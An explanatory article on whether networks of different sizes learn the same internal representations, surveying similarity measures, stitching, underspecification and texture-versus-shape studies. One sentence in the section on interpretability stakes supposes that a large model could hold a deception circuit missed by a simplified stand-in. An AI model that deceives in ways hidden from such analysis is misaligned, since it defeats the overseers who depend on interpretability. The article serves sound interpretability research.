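# Do small and large neural networks learn the same internal representations for the same task?

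## The question, and what a reader needs to know about networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing rules for it. Networks for the same task can differ greatly in size. Imagine two networks that take a photograph and output a number near 1 if it shows a dog and near 0 if it does not. The small one has a few hundred thousand adjustable numbers, the large one has several hundred million, and they give the same answer on every photograph in their training set. Researchers have asked whether two such networks must also resemble each other internally and, if not, whether they do anyway.

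Li, Yosinski and colleagues raised this question early, in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The networks were identical except for their random starting points, and each correctly classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of a separate test set. Networks with such similar scores might work in largely the same way internally, or they might have learned "radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly".

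To recognize dogs, the small network might respond to the texture of fur and little else. The large one might have separate detectors for ears, snouts and fur, and give a high output only when several of them are active together. The two networks' answers would be the same, so comparing them would not reveal this difference.

### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is nothing more than a small sum. Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of course notes, gives the formula:

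output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the neuron's inputs. Each has a weight w, which sets how strongly and in which direction that input affects the total, and the bias b shifts the total up or down. The activation function f is a simple fixed rule that converts the total into the neuron's activation. A common one, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

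Suppose a neuron for "dog head" has three inputs: floppy ear, snout and fur. Their weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the bias is −1.2. A photograph of a spaniel might give input values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.25 − 1.2 = 0.75, so the neuron is active. A cat might give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The fur value is high, but the total is −0.45, which ReLU turns into zero.

A layer is a set of neurons side by side, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. The first layer takes in the pixels, the last gives the answer, and the ones between are called hidden layers. Without activation functions, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Width is the number of neurons per layer, and depth is the number of layers. Widening two fully connected layers from 100 neurons each to 1,000 each increases the number of weights between them from 10,000 to a million.

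The universal approximation theorem, described in the same course notes, shows that a network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. For many functions, a deeper network reaches the same accuracy with fewer weights. A shallow, wide network and a deep, narrow one can therefore give nearly identical answers without having layers that obviously correspond.

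Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The loss might be the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the correct answers. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The starting weights must be random because two neurons in the same layer with exactly the same weights would get the same corrections and remain identical. Researchers call the random starting point of a training run its seed, and two seeds give two separately trained networks.

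### Why many settings of the weights fit the same data

For many networks, many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so training runs need not all end at the same one. Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, such as requiring the output for a particular photograph to equal a particular value. In three-dimensional space, one equation typically leaves a surface and two equations leave a curve, so each equation removes one dimension. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved the corresponding statement for networks. If a network has n weights and biases and d training examples, with n greater than d, the settings that fit the data perfectly generally form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions. A dog detector with one output, 10 million weights and 100,000 labelled photographs would have a solution set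 (all the settings that fit the training data equally well) of 9.9 million dimensions.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function. ReLU is not strictly smooth, because it has a corner at zero, but rounded versions of it are. "Generally" means that the data may need a tiny change first. The surface could also be empty, meaning that no perfect fit exists. Cooper shows that one does exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Most real networks are far narrower than that, and for them Cooper's later *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states only an expectation that perfect fits exist. The 2018 paper also extends the theorem to networks with several outputs, where each example imposes one equation per output. With 1,000 outputs instead of one, the 100,000 photographs impose 100 million equations on 10 million weights,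 so comparing the two numbers no longer implies that the weights have any freedom.

Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, often fall outside the theorem as well. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines Pythia models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, each trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Even in these models, the weights are never unique. Li and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same.

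That last example also shows why the size of a solution set can be misleading. Reordering neurons changes the weights but nothing important about the network. A solution set with millions of dimensions could contain very different dog detectors, but the number of dimensions alone doesn't prove that it does, let alone that gradient descent finds them.

### Features and representations

Comparing the insides of two networks therefore means comparing their representations rather than their weights. A layer's representation is the activations it produces over a set of inputs, which can be pictured as a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in a single neuron or in a direction, which is a weighted mix of neurons. For example, a network has a "floppy ear" feature if some neuron or direction takes a high value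 for photographs with floppy ears and a low value for the rest.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced features of this kind through InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later layers contain detectors for things like floppy ears. Further on, the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head. One set of neurons detects heads facing left, a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and a later neuron responds to both. The task doesn't obviously require this separation, and it somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because a detector for eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement would have been simpler. A second network with the same accuracy might have used that simpler detector.

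A single neuron can also respond to several different things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether neurons that seem to detect meaningful features really do so. Those researchers suspect that networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns.

The word "feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and write with one in mind, that a feature is roughly whatever a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. This suits their purposes, but in a comparison of small and large networks it comes close to assuming the answer, because it supposes that large networks agree on which properties get a neuron and makes the large network the standard for the small one. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that the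 networks people train may be noisy simulations of much larger ones. The simpler definition, a property that a particular network encodes, leaves open whether small and large networks have the same features.

### From the same answers to the same insides

The inference from equal behaviour to equal insides feels like a single move. It has four steps:

1. The two networks agree on the training data.
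2. So they compute the same function, which means that they give the same output for every possible input.
3. So they have the same representation.
4. And this holds across sizes, for a small and a large network as much as for two of equal size.

Each step can fail on its own. The first requires more than equal scores, because two dog detectors that are each right on 90% of the photographs can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if they never get the same photograph wrong. The second generalizes from a finite set of photographs to every possible image, including images unlike any in the set. The third infers how a network reached a result from the result itself, but there is usually more than one way to reach the same result, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6.

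Networks of the same size might match each other perfectly even if a small network lacks room for some of what a large one encodes. Comparing networks of different sizes also requires choosing a looser standard of sameness than identical activations, because a layer of 50 neurons and a layer of 5,000 cannot have literally the same activations.

The conclusion could still be true even though a step in the argument fails. Two networks might end up with the same ear and snout detectors because they learned from the same photographs by the same procedure, even if their outputs don't require it. A proof can establish what the outputs require, but proving that other solutions exist doesn't establish how often training reaches them, which we have to find out by experiment.

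### Anna Karenina and snowflakes

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, named the two extreme possibilities, which they call cartoons. In the "snowflakes" scenario, exponentially many networks do a task well, and their internal representations have little in common. Changing the random seed is enough to produce an incompatible network, and changing the width or training data may make the networks differ even more. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the Tolstoy novel that opens by saying happy families are all alike, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations.

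Bansal and colleagues draw two predictions from the second picture. One, "all roads lead to Rome", is that the early layers of one successful network should work inside another without much loss of accuracy. The other, "more is better", is that a network that is larger, or has trained on more data or for longer, should have better versions of the same features, so its early layers should improve a weaker network that receives them. If so, the large dog network's ear and snout detectors should make the small network more accurate.

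"More is better" implies some difference between the networks' representations. If the large network's ear detector is better than the small one's, the two representations are not identical, and a strict reader could count that as a failure of step 4. The Anna Karenina picture is best read as allowing representations to differ in quality but not in kind.

Two networks can also be partly similar. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, distinguishes a weak form of this hypothesis from a strong one. Under the weak form, networks share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently. For example,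 both dog networks might check for ears and a snout and combine the results, but use very different activations to represent "ear". Under the strong form, the encodings also converge.

### What depends on the answer

This question matters most to researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside networks. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that much of their detailed work is on small and mid-sized models, and that extending it to models with more than 70 billion weights is still a challenge. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, attributes the preference for small models to a general belief that large ones are harder to analyze, a belief Venkatesh disputes. Researchers need a reason to think that what they learn from small models applies to large ones, but Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for when a finding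 about one model applies to another.

Olah and colleagues compare studying neural networks to studying cells. There would be little point in studying cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different parts. If universality holds in its strongest sense, they imagine researchers compiling a "periodic table of visual features" that applies across models. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to study a few models that matter to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues think their kind of research could continue in that case, but its results would apply to far fewer models.

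One policy proposal openly depends on the answer. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) want the law to require any laboratory that releases a leading AI model to also release a small "analog" of it, with between 0.5% and 5% of its weights. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and then distil the large model into it, which means training the small model to imitate the large one's outputs. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost under $100,000. Outside researchers could look for dangers and remedies in the analog, and the laboratory would apply the findings to the original. The proposal depends on findings carrying over reliably, and its defenders cite both experiments on such transfers and the similarity of representations across models. Distillation moves the two models towards step 1 of the inference by making their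 outputs more alike, but it doesn't directly match their internal representations.

Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about another kind of stand-in, the simplified models that researchers build to imitate a large network's internal activity in a more readable form. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so the original may contain a circuit that produces deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

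## What it can mean for two representations to be the same

Testing step 3 of the inference, that two networks with the same outputs have the same representation, requires a definition of "same". *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys 53 measures for comparing networks, some based on outputs and some on internal activations. The internal measures vary mainly in which differences between two layers they ignore. A strict measure might ignore only the order of the neurons, while a loose one might count any two layers as the same if they are equally useful to the rest of the network.

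The standards below run roughly from strict to loose. In each case, both networks receive the same photographs, so their activation tables have the same rows, though the number of columns may differ.

### The same neurons

Suppose the detector for floppy ears is neuron 3 in one dog network and neuron 17 in the other, and every other neuron also has an exact counterpart. The two tables of activations then differ only in the order of their columns. Since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, this difference is trivial on almost any view.

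To check for it, researchers use correlation, which is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall in step across the photographs and 0 when they have no linear relation. They pair each neuron j in one network with a partner p(j) in the other and choose the pairing with the highest average:

matching score = (1/D) × Σⱼ corr(xⱼ, y₍p(j)₎)

Here D is the number of neurons, and xⱼ and y₍p(j)₎ are the columns of activations for neuron j and its partner. Correlation doesn't depend on a neuron's scale or baseline, so an ear detector with values from 0 to 50 can match one with values from 0 to 1.

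Strict pairing requires layers of equal width. If one layer has 50 neurons and the other has 5,000, then 4,950 neurons have no partner. Li and colleagues also used a relaxed version in which one neuron can be the partner of several. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, use a more general method called soft matching. Each neuron has a weight of 1/50 in the narrow layer and 1/5,000 in the wide layer, and an algorithm finds the best way to distribute the first set of weights over the second. Each neuron in the small network is therefore matched to the equivalent of 100 neurons in the large one. The match is excellent if those 100 are near-copies of a single ear detector, and worse if they are separate detectors for spaniel ears, beagle ears and so on.

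### The same layer, rotated

A layer might have two neurons, one for ears and one for snouts. Each activation is measured relative to that neuron's average, so it can be negative. Four photographs with the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form the corners of a square on a graph. Rotating the square by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

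Each neuron in the rotated layer now mixes ear and snout, and no pairing of old and new neurons gives an average correlation above 0.71. But the distances and angles between the photographs' activation vectors are unchanged. The ear feature still exists, as a diagonal direction instead of a single neuron. So if a feature can be a direction, the two layers have the same features, even though they fail the test of matching neurons.

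The orthogonal Procrustes method tests for this kind of sameness by finding the rotation or reflection that brings one table of activations closest to the other, then measuring the remaining difference. When the tables differ in width, researchers add columns of zeros to the narrower one or compress the wider one by dropping the directions in which its activations vary least across the photographs.

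Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, requires no search. For each pair of photographs i and j, it multiplies their activations neuron by neuron and adds up the products, after subtracting each neuron's average. The sum, Sᵢⱼ, is large when the two photographs activate the same neurons. Doing the same in the other network gives Tᵢⱼ, and linear CKA compares the two sets of numbers:

CKA = Σ SᵢⱼTᵢⱼ / √(Σ Sᵢⱼ² × Σ Tᵢⱼ²)

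The sums run over all pairs of photographs. Rotation changes none of the Sᵢⱼ, so CKA between the original square and the rotated one is exactly 1. Multiplying every activation by the same number also leaves CKA unchanged. CKA can compare layers of different widths, because 1,000 photographs give a 1,000 by 1,000 table of similarities whether a layer has 50 neurons or 5,000.

### Any linear map

Now stretch the first axis of the original square tenfold, so that the activations are (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The original table of similarities has eight entries of 1 or −1, and the rest are zero. In the new table, four of those eight become 100 or −100. Therefore

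CKA = (4 × 100 + 4 × 1) / √(8 × 40,004) = 404 / 565.7 ≈ 0.71

The stretching loses no information, because dividing the first axis by ten recovers the original layer exactly. Both layers encode the dogs' ears and snouts, but in the stretched one a difference in ears moves two photographs ten times as far apart as the same difference in snouts. The two layers are therefore the same under a definition that ignores differences a linear map can undo, but not under one that compares distances.

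The corresponding measure is the fit of a linear regression. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, again with averages subtracted, and W a table of weights:

R² = 1 − min_W ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. R² is 1 if every neuron in Y is an exact weighted sum of neurons in X. The two networks can have different numbers of neurons, since W has one row for each neuron in X and one column for each neuron in Y. R² depends on which network is used to predict the other, which is useful for comparing networks of different sizes. The neurons of a large dog network might predict all 50 neurons of a small one perfectly, while those 50 predict the large network's 5,000 poorly. That would suggest that the large network has the small one's features and others too.

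Supporters of this looser standard argue that the next layer takes weighted sums of a layer's activations, and its weights can undo any invertible linear map. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, critics reply that such maps affect training. They also point out that the standard becomes meaningless when a layer has more neurons than there are photographs. With 5,000 neurons and 1,000 photographs, a regression can usually fit any target exactly, whatever the network has learned.

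Testing the fit on fresh inputs helps but may not remove the problem entirely. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial activations with a known correlation. When the true correlation was 0.5, the best rotation gave 0.496 on fresh inputs, and an unrestricted linear map gave 0.588.

### The same neighbours

A still different standard asks only whether the same photographs lie close together. For each photograph i, list its k nearest neighbours in one network, Aₖ(i), and in the other, Bₖ(i), and count how many appear on both lists:

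neighbour overlap = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

N is the number of photographs. If k is 10 and the lists share four photographs on average, the overlap is 0.4. One common variant divides by the number of distinct photographs across the two lists, so two lists that share four would score 4/16, or 0.25. The width of the layers again doesn't matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this measure compares which inputs are near each other, not how near they are.

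Suppose each dog network arranges its photographs in tight groups along a single direction. The small one puts huskies at 0, poodles at 1 and cats at 2, and the large one swaps the huskies and poodles. If every photograph's ten nearest neighbours are in its own group and are the same in both networks, the overlap is 1. But no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because it would have to swap the huskies and poodles while leaving the cats in place.

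The overlap can also fall when the linear fit is perfect. In the stretched square, the photograph at (0, 1) is much closer to the one at (0, −1) than to the other two, which were originally its nearest neighbours. With k set to 2, the overlap falls to 0.75. It stays at 1 if nearness is measured by the angle between activations instead of the distance.

| Change to the four activations | Neuron matching | Linear CKA | Linear fit (R²) | Neighbour overlap (k = 2) |
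|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First axis stretched tenfold | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.75 by distance, 1 by angle |

So passing one test doesn't guarantee passing every looser one. Even neuron matching, which is intuitively the strictest test, gives the stretched square a perfect score, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of each neuron.

### Interchangeable in use

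The measures so far compare tables of activations without considering what the rest of the network does with them. Stitching tests that directly. A researcher takes the early layers of network B and the late layers of network A, freezes the weights of both, and joins them through a simple trainable map s. Only s is trained. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min_s L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

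where r is the early part of B, A₍>ℓ₎ is everything in A after layer ℓ, L is the error on the task, and the small circles mean that the output of one part becomes the input of the next. A penalty of zero means that B's early layers serve A as well as A's own did. A negative penalty means that they serve it better. The map takes as many inputs as B's layer has neurons and produces as many outputs as A expects, so the widths can differ. Image networks also arrange their activations in a grid, and if the grids differ in size, the researcher resizes one first, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes.

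The map has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could learn to detect dogs by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. The combined network performed much worse than the trained one, especially when the join came late in the network, so the map could not make up for the untrained layers by itself.

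They see several advantages in stitching over CKA. Adding 1,000 neurons of pure noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can give those neurons a weight of zero. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, while CKA can only show that they differ. And a drop of three percentage points in accuracy is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. The drawback is that the result depends on the task.

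Because of that dependence, the test can miss differences between representations. The large network might group dogs by breed, while the small one mixes all breeds together in one cluster, far from everything else. A poodle would then have mostly different neighbours in the two networks. But the late layers of the large network only have to distinguish dogs from non-dogs, so the map can send the small network's whole dog cluster to a region those layers classify as "dog", and the hybrid would make no mistakes.

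Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers at different depths of small ResNets, a common type of image network. Accuracy could remain high even when a late layer of one network fed a much earlier layer of another. They suggest that the map between the layers produces activations that differ from those the receiving layers normally get but lead to similar results. One safeguard is to fit the map to the receiving network's own activations instead of training it on the task.

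### The same algorithm

The weak form of universality allows two networks to share an algorithm but encode its steps differently. Both dog networks might, like InceptionV1, detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combine them. The small network might do this in two adjacent layers, with one neuron for each direction. The large one might use ten layers and encode head direction along a curve that no linear map can straighten. Stitching with a linear map could then fail at every layer, even though both networks run the same algorithm.

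This standard does not depend on where a step happens or how the network encodes its result. No formula for comparing two tables of activations can show that two networks meet it, because the tables record the results of a computation, not the steps that produced them. For the same reason, two layers can be interchangeable even if the layers before them computed the same activations in different ways. To test whether the networks meet this standard, researchers have to trace the connections or change activations and observe the effects.

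### Disagreement between measures

These differences matter in real networks. When Bansal and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random seed, stitching lowered accuracy by at most about three points, while CKA varied between architectures and could be as low as 0. A reader who saw only the CKA scores might conclude that some of these networks had learned different representations. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that different measures can give materially different results for the same pair of networks, citing *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of language models with 7 billion weights.

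CKA can be high when two representations differ in important ways, and low when they are nearly identical. It gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss the loss of a smaller but important one. In the stretched square, deleting the second axis makes the third and fourth photographs indistinguishable, but CKA between the layers before and after the deletion is still above 0.9999. If those photographs show a husky and a wolf, a dog detector can no longer use the layer to tell them apart. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment on real networks in which removing parts of a representation cut accuracy by more than 15 percent, but CKA still indicated high similarity. Conversely, shifting the activations for a single input can reduce the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, without making the classes any harder to separate.

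Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, put 24 similarity measures through six tests on 14 network architectures, and none did well on every test. One test, for example, checks whether a measure can distinguish networks trained with different amounts of random labelling. A measure based on neighbour overlap had the best average rank on one of the tests, but it placed anywhere from 1st to 18th depending on the networks and the data.

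Wu and colleagues applied seven similarity measures to 35 image networks trained on the same photographs. They sorted the networks into six families by design and training method, then tested how clearly each measure separated the families. Their main score, d′, is the gap between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between inputs in one network with those in the other, scored highest at 3.95, followed by CKA at 3.91, soft matching at 3.59, the best rotation at 2.96 and linear regression at 2.09. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which allows linear maps on both sides, scored 1.55 and 1.02.

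The more flexible the map, the more alike the families looked. This might mean that all the networks encode much the same information but arrange it differently, or that flexible measures miss real differences. Wu and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. The benchmark also can't show whether size matters, because its families mix sizes. ResNets with 18 layers and with 152 layers belong to the same family, so a measure scores better if it finds them similar, even though whether they are similar is the question here. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same 35 networks, acknowledges that the criterion rests on human intuition and that networks from different families may really have converged.

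The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) scored 27 representations of speech on how closely each reproduced the acoustic layout of vowels, which is known independently of any network. CKA, the best rotation and representational similarity analysis ranked the 27 in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of that agreement came from easy cases such as untrained networks. With these controls removed, the correlations among the remaining 16 representations were between 0.78 and 0.91.

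They then varied the vowels. On average, trained speech models beat simple measurements of sound frequencies by 0.0545. But estimates of this gap from two random sets of five English vowel categories differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the gap. Rankings of the 16 representations were more consistent when they used more vowels. Rankings from two random sets of 14 categories correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.31 for two sets of five. Khaous and Wisniewski averaged many recordings into each category, so their figures don't carry over directly to comparisons of single photographs. Still, a comparison of two dog networks on five breeds may not hold for other breeds.

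The inputs alone can also create similarity. Klabunde and colleagues report that two random networks can have a higher CKA than two networks trained for the same task, because photographs that look alike tend to produce similar activations in any network's early layers. Scores can also rise by chance when layers are wide or when a search covers many pairs of layers, a problem that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses.

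### Similar activations and similar content

Two networks can disagree on every photograph and still have a CKA of 1. This happens if one outputs (1, 0) for every dog and (0, 1) for every cat, and the other does the opposite, because swapping the two columns turns one table of outputs into the other. Klabunde and colleagues give this as a reason not to use such measures on outputs, where each column has a fixed meaning. The columns of a hidden layer have no meaning assigned in advance.

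Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, turn this kind of worry into a philosophical objection, starting from a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in poor light. Intuitively, the state represents dogs, and its occurrence when the person sees a horse is an error. But the state correlates even better with "dog or badly lit horse", and if it represents that, there is no error. It also correlates with the pattern of light that a dog reflects. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents.

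Landau and Keren argue that the measures in this section can't determine content either, because they record only how activations vary across inputs. A CKA of 1 between two dog networks wouldn't establish what either network represents, or that both represent the same thing. Landau and Keren direct the argument mainly at the claim that large models are converging on the structure of reality.

The same problem arises in practice. In photographs of people, hair and eyes usually appear together, so a network that relies on hair and one that relies on eyes can have similar activations. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment that exposed such cases using artificial images. These images produced the same activations in one network as the original photographs did, but lacked the usual combinations of features. Similarity to the other network then dropped drastically. For dogs, pictures with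 the ears hidden would separate an ear detector from a snout detector. Better inputs can rule out some of the competing interpretations, but probably not all of them, because it is hard to imagine a photograph that separates "dog" from "the light pattern typical of dogs".

People who use these measures can reply that they never claimed to measure content in the philosopher's sense. Landau and Keren accept this, and they consider it sound and useful to use "representation" in the engineering sense of an internal encoding that a model can use. In that sense, photographs are enough to test whether two networks share a floppy-ear feature.

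A more ambitious reply uses the theories that Landau and Keren themselves recommend, which hold that a state's content depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. Some of these theories require an evolutionary history, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions acquired through learning, which would cover trained networks. If use determines content, stitching is relevant evidence, because it tests whether one network's late layers can use another's activations. CKA and related measures also have some connection to use. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many similarity measures amount to comparing what the best weighted sums of activations could extract from each layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures to which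 CKA belongs, to derive a limit on the error after stitching.

This reply is incomplete, because a later layer may not extract everything it could. A researcher might be able to tell from a dog network's activations whether the photograph contains grass, even if nothing later in the network depends on that information. To find out whether anything does, the researcher would have to change the grass direction and see whether the output changes. Landau and Keren also recommend causal work like this to identify which later components use an activation and what they use it for.

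## Agreement on the training data does not fix behaviour elsewhere

Step 2 of the inference moves from agreement on the training data to agreement on every possible input. Step 3 concerns the separate question of whether agreement on every input would determine what happens inside the networks.

Suppose that every dog in the training photographs has both dog-like fur and a dog-like outline, and that nothing else in them has either. No training example has just one of these features, so a network can classify such cases either way and still get a perfect score on the training set. Four functions therefore fit the data: one detects fur, one detects outlines, one requires both, and one accepts either. They disagree about a hairless dog, which has only the outline, and a shaggy rug, which has only the fur.

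The number of functions that fit the training data grows quickly as more properties occur together. If the training dogs also all stand on grass, and nothing else does, six of the eight combinations are missing and 2⁶ = 64 functions fit perfectly. A fourth such property raises the number to 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Adding a million more ordinary dogs on grass would not eliminate any of these functions, but in the original case with two properties, a single hairless dog would eliminate two of the four.

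*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. New photographs from the same source therefore don't help distinguish these networks, because the dogs in them also have both fur and outlines.

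They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.8, D = 2 and β = 0.35, D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, but about 8% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 58% with the second. The model is exactly right in both cases, but the early data don't contain enough information to choose between the two pairs.

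A misleading dataset causes a different kind of failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Any network that was as accurate as possible on those pictures would use the ink, so separate training runs should fail in the same way on patients without marks. If several cues fit the data equally well, separate runs may rely on different cues and fail in different ways.

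### Networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50, differing only in their random seed, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They also took a larger network, BiT, that had already been trained on 300 million images, and separately trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet.

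They then ran the networks on stress tests, which are sets of pictures that differ from the training data in a known way. One contains ImageNet photographs degraded by effects such as pixelation. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
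|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies vary about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's score on ordinary pictures and its score on damaged ones. The spread on ObjectNet is much smaller than on pixelated photographs, but a spread that large would still occur only about 0.2% of the time if errors fell on the networks at random.

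Average scores also hide disagreements about individual pictures. On average, a pair of the ResNets gave different answers to 16% of ordinary test photographs and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Most of the rise probably comes from the networks making more mistakes, since they were wrong on three out of four ObjectNet pictures and disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate on both sets. The 16% is arguably more informative, because networks with the same design, the same training data and practically the same score still computed noticeably different functions on the kind of photographs they had trained on. However, D'Amour and colleagues matched the networks on accuracy, not on their answers to each training photograph, so this is a looser test than step 2 requires.

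They also mathematically analysed a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while the second layer learns. Two such networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary data. But for each network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. An adversary has to calculate this shift from the network's own weights, so it is unlikely to occur by accident.

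### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The images covered 16 categories, and all four networks in the study could classify the source pictures correctly. For both people and networks, the researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, then calculated the share that matched the shape.

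For people, that share was 95.9%. For the networks, all trained on ImageNet, it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). So if the outline of a dog were filled with elephant skin, people would nearly always answer "dog", while ResNet-50 would be more likely to answer "elephant".

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs without seeing the outlines of objects. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an outline. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

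They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape share was 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape. Unlike the fur and outline detectors, though, the two ResNets are not matched, because the new one classified 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the original.

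*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on texture. It points out that the elephant skin in these pictures also covers the background, which makes texture more prominent than shape, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as a snout, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. On this evidence, a typical ResNet recognizes dogs mainly by local shapes, and neither fur nor the whole outline matters very much.

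Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that human raters often disagreed about which textures the original pictures showed. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original test but 0.49, or practically even, on a cleaner set they built.

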